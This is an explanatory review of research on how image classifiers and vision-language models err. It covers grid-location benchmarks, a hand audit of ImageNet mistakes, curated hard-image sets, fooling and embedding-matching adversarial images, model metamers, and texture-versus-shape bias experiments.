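GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored within three points of people when it only had to identify what the image contained, but it was right less than half the time when it had to give a position. Gemini was weaker than GPT-4o on contents and better on positions. A single score for the grid would hide this difference.

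Fan and colleagues also tested what caused the errors. They first erased every picture except the one in question, leaving it at its original size and place, and all eight models improved. They then showed that picture alone as the whole image, which gave it more pixels, and the models interpreted it correctly. The first step brought the larger gain for most models, so neighbouring pictures had hurt their performance more than the loss of detail had.

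Resemblance between the pictures had a smaller effect. Five of the eight models improved by about two to seven points when the researchers combined pictures that looked less alike, and the other three got slightly worse. Every model scored lower when the image contained more pictures.

The models' mistakes don't seem to come only from misunderstanding phrases such as "top left". When the researchers printed a number by each picture and referred to it in the question, Gemini's score rose from 80.0 to 83.3 percent and GPT-4V's from 62.2 to 64.0, but GPT-4o's fell from 81.6 to 79.0.

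*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* introduced the Muffin and Chihuahua dataset in September 2026. This dataset also numbers every cell, and it includes much larger grids. Its 3,600 images all come from Yao's 16 pictures. A program randomly flips, rotates, blurs or brightens the pictures and packs them into grids of 1 to 256 cells. One task is to say whether the cell with a given number holds a muffin or a chihuahua, so guessing scores 50 percent. The other is to give the cell number of a single muffin hidden among chihuahuas.

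The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open vision-language model, and versions they had retrained to use a zoom tool. The tool returns an enlarged piece of the image. The table compares the original model with one retrained version, which did the first task both with and without the tool.

| Grid | Named cell: original | Named cell: retrained, no zoom | Named cell: retrained, zoom | Lone muffin: original | Lone muffin: guessing |
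|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 79.0% | – | – |
| 2 × 2 | 86.5% | 89.75% | 95.0% | 90.25% | 25% |
| 4 × 4 | 83.5% | 86.25% | 95.25% | 76.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 69.25% | 67.25% | 88.5% | 56.75% | 1.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 57.75% | 56.25% | 75.25% | 1.75% | 0.4% |

The first row tests only recognition, because the model doesn't have to locate a picture in a grid with one cell. The original model still got about one picture in ten wrong. These were real confusions between a dog and a cake, although some of the pictures were upside down or blurred. Showing the same pictures in a grid with others caused the much larger drop in accuracy, from 89.5 to 57.75 percent.

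Part of that fall could come from lost detail. The researchers shrank large images to at most 3.92 million pixels, or about 1,980 on each side, so each cell in the 16 by 16 grid was at most 124 pixels wide, while the source pictures are 186 pixels wide. But a lack of pixels can't be the main reason accuracy fell to 69.25 percent in the 8 by 8 grid, where cells were about 247 pixels wide at three of the four image sizes.

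The model's results on the 8 by 8 grid also differed between the two tasks. If it guessed evenly whenever it couldn't identify what was in the named cell, its score of 69.25 percent means that it could identify the contents 38.5 percent of the time. Yet it found the lone muffin among 64 cells 56.75 percent of the time. It could often find the muffin and read the number printed on it, but it had more trouble starting from a number and finding the right cell. The first result alone might have suggested that the model couldn't tell muffins from chihuahuas at that size.

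Consistent with this, the same retrained model's accuracy on the 16 by 16 grid rose from 56.25 to 75.25 percent when it could enlarge part of the image. Across the zooming models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how much of the target cell the enlarged piece covered. Zooming both removes neighbours and adds pixels, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two helped, though Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing the neighbours mattered more.

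Retraining lowered accuracy on single pictures. The version in the table fell to 79 percent when it used the tool, and another version, trained longer and without the tool, fell to 72.75 percent. Skill with crowded images evidently doesn't guarantee skill with single ones. All the models tested on this dataset are small, and GPT-4o and the first Gemini models are well over two years old, so these scores are a poor guide to the largest models of late 2026. But the distinction between recognising and locating applies to any model that receives a whole grid.

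### Checking ImageNet's errors by hand

ImageNet photographs mostly avoid the problem of cells, since the classifier gets one photograph and gives one answer. But the label it must match can be wrong, or only one of several correct answers. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, therefore looked at every apparent mistake that a strong classifier made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that one model called "bagel".

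The classifier was a vision transformer with 3 billion weights. It matched the single official label on 89.5 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs. An earlier team had found that roughly a fifth of the photographs have more than one valid label, and had listed the acceptable labels for a smaller set of them. On that set, when any acceptable label counted as correct, the classifier was right 96.3 percent of the time, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

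Five of the researchers reviewed the supposed mistakes as a panel. For 221 of the photographs, the classifier had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had yet judged it. All five examined each of these photographs alongside the classifier's answer, its softmax confidence and the accepted labels. They discussed each disagreement and then voted, counting a tie as unclear. In this round they removed 140 supposed mistakes because either the classifier's answer was correct or the official label was wrong.

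The discussion mattered because one panellist often noticed something the other four had missed. In one case, the classifier had labelled a yellow car as a taxi, though no taxi sign was visible. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and accepted the label after finding the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

A second review covered the remaining 536 cases and overturned some of the earlier team's verdicts. In the end the panel set aside 298 of the 676, or 44 percent, as correct, unclear or badly labelled. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel sorted them by type. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

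| Type of mistake | Share | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | 242 | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Naming a class similar to something missing from the list | 14.3% | 54 | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 52 | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and mouse but no computer |
| An unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 30 | A stove labelled "hamper" |

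The panel separately rated each mistake as major or minor. Major mistakes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the labels. Minor mistakes were subtler, such as mixing up a kuvasz and a Great Pyrenees, two large white dog breeds. The classifier made 155 major mistakes, about 41 percent of the total.

These counts suggest that a good classifier rarely makes startling confusions on photographs like ImageNet's. Fewer than one photograph in a hundred produced a mistake that would strike a person as obviously wrong, and about one in four hundred produced a mistake attributed to a spurious correlation. More than three quarters of the real mistakes involved things that resemble each other, many of which people also find hard to tell apart.

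The 97.9 percent accuracy that Vasudevan and colleagues report after their corrections is probably a little too high, because the panel checked only photographs on which the classifier disagreed with the accepted labels. If the classifier repeated a wrong label, its answer still counted as correct. They also acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement to decide what counted as a mistake and how bad it was, and that they are not experts on dogs or other animals.

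Other results suggest that these proportions aren't peculiar to one model. The panel reviewed a second classifier, Greedy Soups, which made 249 real mistakes, of which 35.7 percent were major. The mix of mistake types was similar. The second classifier corrected 209 of the first one's mistakes but made 170 mistakes where the first had been right. The panel also sampled 100 of the first classifier's apparent errors on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs. It threw out 47 and rated 41.5 percent of the rest as major.

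No pair of classes dominated the mistakes. The two most common confusions, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri (both lemurs), occurred five times each, so mops and komondors can't have been confused more than five times. Most pairs occurred once or twice. Collecting more pictures of a few troublesome classes would prevent only a small share of the mistakes.

The audit also found that 797 validation photographs had exact copies in the training set, each with a different label. Many showed hard cases such as similar dog breeds, and others had several valid labels. The classifier matched the official label on only 42.5 percent of these photographs, but it gave an acceptable answer on 93.4 percent of those with a full list of labels. Most of its apparent failures here came from disagreements among annotators about the same photograph.

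The 52 spurious correlations are the most relevant to confusions between things that look unrelated. To investigate some of them, the researchers looked up the ten training photographs whose embeddings were closest to the misclassified one. The classifier labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as "shovel". All ten of the closest photographs showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation photographs was upright or outdoors. For one picture that the classifier labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten closest photographs showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

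The classifier may have labelled the hammer a shovel because of the outdoor setting, the hammer's upright position, the outline of its handle, the colour of the ground, or some combination of these. All of these cues appeared together in the same photographs. An audit can show which situations go with an error, but finding out which cues the classifier used requires changing one while keeping the others fixed. The panel's category for the error, "spurious correlation", is likewise an interpretation and not a measurement of what happened in the network.

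### Photographs chosen because models fail

Judging 676 apparent mistakes by hand to find 155 bad ones is slow, so some researchers collect the failures directly. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues gathered unaltered photographs from the web and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, got only about 2 percent of them right, so the errors weren't specific to ResNet-50.

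The researchers had removed the easy photographs, so the 2 percent does not measure how well classifiers do on ordinary ones. Low scores on ImageNet-A now mainly reflect the limits of classifiers from the late 2010s. By 2022 CoCa, a much larger model trained on images and text, scored about 90 percent on the set without training on ImageNet's own labels.

Vasudevan and colleagues built a smaller set on the same principle, but drew it from the major mistakes in their audit. The set, ImageNet-M, contains 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. The classifier they had audited got none right, because the set includes only photographs it had misclassified. The other three got 9, 19 and 24 right, and a version of CoCa that was not used to choose the photographs got 42.

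Older and weaker networks, as far back as AlexNet, mostly got between 10 and 25 of the 68 images right, while the strong classifier got none. This is because the set consists of mistakes made by particular strong models, and older networks make different mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues warn that a set chosen this way may prove easy for later models, as happened with ImageNet-A.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, used embeddings instead of labels to select pairs of images. They searched ImageNet and a large web collection for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two images in such a pair have nearly the same embedding in CLIP but clearly different ones in DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. The images are unaltered, and the comparison with DINOv2 helps exclude near-duplicates.

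The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as which way an animal was facing. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions, each with two possible answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25 percent. People scored 95.7 percent, Gemini 40.7 percent and GPT-4V 38.7 percent. The other models in the original test scored below 25 percent, and several of them used CLIP to process images.

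Scoring by pairs explains how a model can do worse than chance. If a model gives the same answer for both images, it gets one right and one wrong, so it scores zero for the pair. We would expect this from a model whose embeddings of the two images hardly differ. Such a failure is close to excessive invariance in real photographs, though many of the pairs would still share a label such as "dog", and missing the difference would not reduce the accuracy of a classifier that had to give only that label.

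The thresholds exclude any pair that both CLIP and DINOv2 place close together, even if people see an obvious difference, so the search misses differences that both models fail to detect. Since Tong and colleagues kept only pairs that met both conditions, the scores measure how models handle such pairs, but they don't measure how often the pairs would turn up in an ordinary photo album.

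## Images constructed so that a model treats them as the same

Tong and colleagues searched a collection of photographs, which can only find pairs that somebody has photographed. A researcher with access to a model can instead compute an image that the model will treat like a chosen photograph. Such images show how different two images can be while the model still treats them as the same, but not how often it confuses ordinary photographs. Depending on the method, the computed image must share with real photographs a label assigned with confidence, a whole embedding or the activations at some internal layer.

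### Static and patterns with confident labels

A fooling image is one that a classifier labels with high confidence but that people don't recognise as any object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, their program kept the image to which AlexNet had so far given the highest confidence for that label. At each step it copied one of these images, changed the copy at random and ran it through AlexNet. If AlexNet gave the copy higher confidence for any label than it had given that label's current image, the copy replaced that image. The program used only AlexNet's confidences, so it didn't need the network's weights.

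The results depended on how the program stored an image. In the direct version, it stored and mutated each pixel's colour values separately, starting from random static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59 percent, although the static for 45 labels reached at least 99 percent. In the indirect version, the program stored a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour. Changing the formula changes the whole picture at once, and the sine waves and bell curves in it produce stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. These patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural images. The search did find static that AlexNet confidently labels a lion, but for most labels only the patterns reached high confidence. A network trained on the MNIST digits was much easier to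 fool. Within 50 generations, the search had found static for every digit that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, because visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred some using the same kind of formula. But many of the patterns made sense only to someone who already knew the label. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A pattern needs only the cues that separate its label from the other 999, so it can leave out the rest of the object. Pale stripes, for example, scored as highly as a komondor.

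Many patterns also repeated one motif. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. They conclude that AlexNet relied on local features more than on an object's overall structure. They argue that otherwise a picture with many pairs of fox ears should score lower than a picture with one pair.

Images that fooled the network were hardest to make for dog and cat labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's many dog and cat pictures may have left the network less prone to overfitting on those classes. They also suggest that softmax may have divided the confidence among similar breeds. If one breed's logit is 10 and the other 999 logits are 0, that breed gets a confidence of about 0.96. If a second breed's logit is also 10, each gets about 0.49. A pattern that raises the logits of many dog breeds by similar amounts may therefore get a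 low confidence for each breed, even if nearly all the confidence goes to dogs.

One possible defence is to give the network a label for fooling images. The researchers added a 1,001st class containing 9,000 of the patterns, retrained the network and bred new patterns against it. The median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures into the new class, including some that people could identify. It had probably learned to recognise formula-made pictures, which are easy to tell from photographs. On MNIST, even 15 rounds of breeding and retraining gave no protection.

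Some patterns bred on one network also got the same label from others. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, about 64 percent of the patterns got the same top label from both, but only 6 percent got at least 99 percent confidence from both. About a fifth got the same top label from AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. Nguyen and colleagues also bred patterns to raise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, that average was at least 90 percent for 231 labels.

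Later researchers used gradients instead of evolutionary algorithms. In *Fooling Examples*, Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023) started with noise or a plain black or white image and followed the gradient towards a chosen label for 300 steps. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network used to calculate the gradients assigned the chosen label to between 94 and 99 percent of the images.

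Getting other networks to give the same label took extra work. When images were computed on ResNet-50 by plain gradient ascent from one kind of random noise, each of three other networks gave the chosen label to at most 3.1 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues added several techniques, such as randomly resizing the image during the calculation so that the pattern would not depend on exact pixel positions. This raised the rate to 61.1 percent on DenseNet-121, but only to 14.7 percent on Inception-v3. When they computed images on three networks together and tested them on a fourth, an average of 64.8 percent got the chosen label if the starting image was black, and 8.2 percent if it was uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely.

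The images also worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service, though the researchers had no access to its internals. The service returned a suitable label for 63.4 percent of the images that began as black, 51.2 percent of those that began as white and 0.2 percent of those that began as uniform noise. The scoring was generous, because the service could return up to ten labels per image and only one had to be roughly similar in meaning, so "animal" counted as correct for a shark. Zhang and colleagues also relied on their own judgement that people could not recognise the images, and didn't ask anyone else to identify them. A pattern of up to 32 brightness levels on a plain black background may be faintly visible.

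### From a goose to a Scottish terrier

A fooling image shares a label with real photographs but need not look like anything. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to reach a recognisable picture of something else while the model kept its original label. Their program starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it computes the difference $\Delta x$ between the target and the current image, and the gradient $g$ of the loss for the source's label. Moving straight along $\Delta x$ would normally lower the confidence for "goose", so the program removes the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$ and moves along the rest:

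$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Because the network's output is a nonlinear function of its input, a step can still lower the confidence slightly. The program adds a small adjustment in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the confidence again. It stops if the confidence falls more than a set amount below its value for the source photograph.

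The toy komondor score illustrates the subtraction. Its gradient is (3, 2, 0), and the dog's cues are 0.9 for cord texture, 0.8 for paleness and 1 for face. Suppose the target is a muffin with 0 for all three cues. The difference is (−0.9, −0.8, −1), and the part along the gradient is about (−0.99, −0.66, 0). Subtracting that part leaves about (0.09, −0.14, −1). A full step produces a picture with cues of about (0.99, 0.66, 0), which still scores 4.3. The dog's face is gone, but the texture and paleness are hardly closer to the muffin's, because more than half of the squared distance to the target lies along the gradient, where the step cannot move. A real image has 150,528 numbers, and each step still rules out only one direction, so the program can get almost all the way to the target.

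With an ordinary ResNet-50, the path from the goose ended in a picture that a person would call a dog, and the network's confidence in "goose" stayed very high throughout. Balasubramanian and colleagues got similar results for every pairing of five photographs: a goose, a Scottish terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. They then ran the method on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. They measured the difference between each final image and its target with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the RMSE averaged 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

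The researchers also checked the straight line from each source photograph to its final image. Pictures along this line look like double exposures, with the goose fading out as the dog fades in. The ordinary ResNet-50's confidence in the source label averaged 0.96 along these lines, compared with 0.99 for the source photographs themselves. Standard adversarial attacks don't produce lines along which confidence stays high. For 1,000 pairs of photographs, the researchers perturbed one so that the network gave it the other's label, then blended the two. The network's confidence in that label was high at both ends, but the median fell to almost zero in between.

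Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a star-like region of images that the network classifies as "goose" with high confidence, with arms extending towards pictures of other classes. They measured how much of the space between two arms also belongs to the region by forming a triangle from a source photograph and two of its final images, then testing 66 blends of the three. They tested ten triangles for each source photograph. The table compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer, each with ordinary and adversarial training.

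| Network | RMSE from target | Confidence: source photograph | Confidence: straight path | Confidence: triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For all four networks, the average confidence along the path is either higher than the confidence on the source photograph or only 0.03 below it, partly because the program's extra push can raise confidence. So the method keeps confidence from falling much, but it doesn't hold it constant as a strict level set would require.

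The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most invariant over the triangles, with a mean confidence of 0.83 against 0.56 for the ordinary version, even though it was less confident about the source photographs. On average, 79 percent of its blends stayed within 0.1 of the source photograph's confidence or exceeded it, compared with 51 percent for the ordinary network. But its final images were further from their targets, with an average error of about 7 brightness levels instead of 2, and a few contained visible traces of the source. For DeiT-S, adversarial training instead lowered the mean triangle confidence, from 0.68 to 0.59.

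An even blend of a goose, a dog and a meerkat also has no clear right answer, since a person might reasonably name all three. The model's high confidence in the middle of a triangle is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than high confidence at a corner, where a person sees only a dog.

If the goose region had an arm only towards terriers, an engineer could try to remove it by training the network on many more goose and terrier pictures. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found arms towards every target they tried, so they expect that training on particular pairs of classes would be ineffective and might take too much computation.

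### Matching a whole embedding

The goose method protects the score for one label and lets the rest of the embedding change, so a different classifier built on the same embedding might still label the final picture a dog. Salman and colleagues matched the whole embedding instead. They started from one photograph, $x_0$, and looked for a change $\Delta x$ that would give it the embedding of a target photograph, $x_t$. Their program minimised the squared distance between the two embeddings:

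$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into an embedding. The program followed the gradient of this loss in small steps. It needed about 25,000 steps at the smallest step size the researchers tried and about 3,000 at the largest.

To match all 1,024 numbers in ImageBind's embedding, the program only has to remove the differences between two photographs that affect the embedding. At least 149,504 independent directions of change in an image leave the embedding unchanged to first order, and two photographs can differ greatly within this null space without affecting how close their embeddings are.

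Suppose two measurements, $a$ and $b$, described every image, and a model's embedding of an image were the single number $10a$. A picture of a church has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 8$, and a picture of a boy has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. Raising the church picture's $a$ by 0.2 gives both pictures an embedding of 5. The church picture still looks like a church because its $b$ is still 8.

Following the gradient leads the program to this solution even without an instruction to keep the change small. The gradient equals the transposed Jacobian, $J^{\top}$, multiplied by the gap between the two embeddings, so it has no component in the Jacobian's null space. Each step therefore changes the image only in directions that affect the embedding at that point.

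Salman and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs of a church building, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry. All five then had nearly the same embedding in ImageBind as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a freshwater fish, and ImageBind classified them the same way. In other examples, it classified cat photographs as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The researchers had to multiply the differences in one set of examples by 50 to make them visible.

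The method also worked when it started from random noise, and on other vision transformers such as BEiT and Swin. Salman and colleagues say it succeeded on every image they used. They present examples, which prove that such images exist, but no success rate over a whole dataset. These images have a wider effect than the altered goose because they also work on other classifiers built on ImageBind's embedding.

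### The photographs before the changes

Balasubramanian and colleagues start with the goose photograph and change it until it nearly matches the terrier photograph, while Salman and colleagues change the church photograph only slightly. Both methods produce a recognisable photograph with a faint added pattern, and one particular model gives it an output that belongs to a different photograph.

The final picture in the goose experiment is therefore an ordinary adversarial example when compared with the untouched terrier photograph. The experiment doesn't show that ResNet-50 confuses the original goose with the original terrier, and both studies contain evidence that models usually distinguish such unaltered pairs. When Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the straight line from the source image even slightly past a final image, the model's confidence dropped rapidly. Salman and colleagues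 found that their photographs had very different embeddings before and after the change, so the originals did not match their targets.

The added patterns also depend on the gradients of one model. They may well have no effect on another network, just as most of Zhang and colleagues' plain gradient images failed on networks other than the one used to compute them. Tong and colleagues' pairs of unaltered photographs are better evidence about ordinary use.

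### Metamers made from noise

In both of these methods, the researchers choose what the final picture will look like. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead fixed only the model's response, without specifying how the picture would look. In colour vision, metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same because they produce the same responses in the eye's three kinds of colour sensor. A model metamer is an image that differs from another in its pixels but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a model.

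A program records a layer's activations for a natural photograph. It then starts from white noise and, with the network's weights fixed, adjusts the pixels step by step until the image produces almost the same activations. A close match at one layer carries over to all later layers. Feather and colleagues accepted the resulting image, called a metamer, only if three measures of the match were far better than for random pairs of photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

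People then saw a photograph or a metamer, followed by a burst of noise, and chose one of 16 categories by clicking on an icon. If a network discarded only what people ignore, they would put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. They usually recognised metamers from the early layers, which keep so much detail that their metamers closely resemble the original. Recognition fell for later layers and came close to chance, about 6 percent, for the last ones. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The result held for all ten networks, including five trained on larger datasets, in two experiments with about 20 people each.

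It follows from the counting argument that a photograph shares its late-layer activations with many images that look like noise. Feather and colleagues found that a search from noise usually ends at one of these, even though recognisable pictures with the same activations also exist, including the original photograph. Each metamer is one sample from a huge set, and the program doesn't sample that set evenly. The noise-like metamers show that a network's later layers can respond to noise as they would to a photograph of, say, a dog, but they don't show the network confusing two recognisable objects.

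Training with category labels does not explain why late-layer metamers are so hard to recognise, because networks trained without labels also had nearly unrecognisable ones. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Constraining the generated images to be smoother helped somewhat, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Late-layer metamers from speech-recognition networks similarly sounded like noise.

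Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores in its late layers is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

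Adversarial training made metamers clearly easier for people to recognise in every version the researchers tried. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Late-layer metamers from adversarially trained models were still harder to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because a person can sometimes guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

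Greater resistance to attack doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Across 26 networks, resistance had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the metamers were, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant to attack, yet the metamers of one were much more recognisable. Its designers had reduced aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network shrinks an image without first smoothing it. The advantage was largest in the middle layers and small in the last ones.

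If metamers are unrecognisable because of quirks specific to each network, an image that matches activations in several networks at once should look more natural. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between networks every few steps while generating each image. They matched activations at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth. Late-layer metamers from single networks were again unrecognisable, but those from a group of four convolutional networks became recognisable. Groups of vision transformers did not produce the same improvement. With adversarially trained transformers, the images looked natural but still scored low on recognition.

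This study used other networks rather than people to judge recognition, so its claim about recognisable images depends on the close agreement between people and networks that Feather and colleagues found. The result also contrasts with the patterns that fooled three networks together in 2014. Those patterns only had to produce a confident label, whereas a metamer has to reproduce thousands of activations in every network, so an unrecognisable image is much less likely to qualify. Lukas and colleagues used networks ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and Swin. Much larger models from 2025 and 2026 may behave differently, but testing them this way requires their weights, which companies often keep private.

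People may have private quirks of this kind too. Feather and colleagues could not test this because the program needs access to every internal response, which nobody has for a brain. Their main argument against it is indirect. Changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the quirks in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them.

### Letting people steer the search

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, partly worked around the lack of access to the brain. They changed a photograph little by little, using the network only to choose the direction of each change and people's answers to decide how large the next one should be. They wanted to find the point at which a person first notices a difference, which marks the edge of the set of images that look the same to that person.

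To choose the directions, the researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and recorded three layers: the first, a later one and the last before the scoring step. For each layer they computed a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over the whole image:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix describes textures but not where things are. The researchers then used a statistical method to split these matrices into independent components and kept the three most important for each layer. A change could increase or decrease any of these components.

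Eight people took part. In each trial, they looked at a fixed point while three pictures appeared off to one side for a fifth of a second each. The first two were the original photograph and a changed version, in random order, and the participants said which of them the third picture matched. The program made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. This rule settles at the size of change that people detect about 71 percent of the time. Each person completed 25 trials in each of 54 conditions, or 1,350 in all.

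People were least sensitive to changes based on the first layer. At the position nearest the fixed point, the average threshold was 50.7 units for that layer, 0.51 for the later layer and 0.17 for the last. Kamao and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly, because the components capture different shares of the variation in each layer. So they also measured how much the pictures had changed at the threshold, using pixel contrast and three measures of image similarity. Overall, on all four measures, people needed a larger change in the picture to notice a first-layer difference.

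Any such change alters the network's features, so the picture is no longer a metamer for the network. If people notice only large changes, the network distinguishes pictures that people treat as the same. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the first layer matches human vision less well than the later two do.

Kamao and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Feather and colleagues, who found the worst mismatch in the last layers, but the two experiments tested different failures. Feather and colleagues kept the network's response fixed and asked whether people could still recognise the object, which reveals information that people need but the network discards. Kamao and colleagues changed the response and asked when people noticed, which reveals differences that affect the network but that people miss. An early layer can keep enough detail for its metamers to look like the original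 photograph and also respond to fine detail that people can't see out of the corner of the eye.

The conflict with Berardino and colleagues is harder to resolve, since they also measured visible distortions and found early layers closer to human vision than deep ones. They used an ordinary VGG16 and computed the distortions separately for each photograph, whereas Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the same directions for every photograph. Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that shared directions may suit early vision poorly if people's sensitivity to fine detail varies between pictures. Their participants also judged whether two pictures looked identical, not what the pictures showed, and a person can notice that a komondor's coat has changed and still call it a komondor.

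## Experiments that remove or swap visual cues

A metamer made from noise can differ from the original photograph in outline, texture, colour and background at once, so it shows that a network ignores something but not which cues the network uses. The hammer labelled "shovel" doesn't show which cues the network used either.

Researchers can test which visual cues a classifier relies on by removing a cue from photographs and counting how many correct answers the classifier loses. They can also combine cues from two objects in one picture and see which object the classifier names. Both methods require an image manipulation that changes only the intended cue, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether their manipulations do this.

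### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Results from BagNets gave them reason to doubt it. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered to gather evidence only from small squares of the image, without using how they are arranged. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

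The researchers first removed cues from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. People and networks both did well on greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings made by an edge detector. But a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings just because its training data contained nothing like them, so these results are weak evidence about shape in particular.

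They then used style transfer to make pictures that look more like photographs but contain contradictory cues. Style transfer adjusts a picture until its activations in a network match those of one photograph, which supplies the content, and the correlations between its activations match those of another, which supplies the style. (These correlations form the same kind of Gram matrix that Kamao and colleagues used.) Combining a cat with a patch of elephant skin in this way produces a cat's outline covered in grey wrinkles. ResNet-50 labelled this picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9 percent confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

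Geirhos and colleagues generated 1,280 pictures this way, using only source images that all four of their networks had labelled correctly. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

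Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that matched the outline in the picture, and $n_t$ is the number that matched the texture. People scored 95.9 percent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

The networks' preference for texture could be changed without changing their architecture. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81 percent, but it classified only 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1 percent for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7 percent. Apparently, a network can learn ImageNet well enough from texture that it makes little use of shape, much as the komondor classifier could do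 well without using the face.

### Objections to the pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to three parts of this design. The most basic objection is that some of the texture images also contained shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. A row of bottles contains bottle outlines, so a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to shape.

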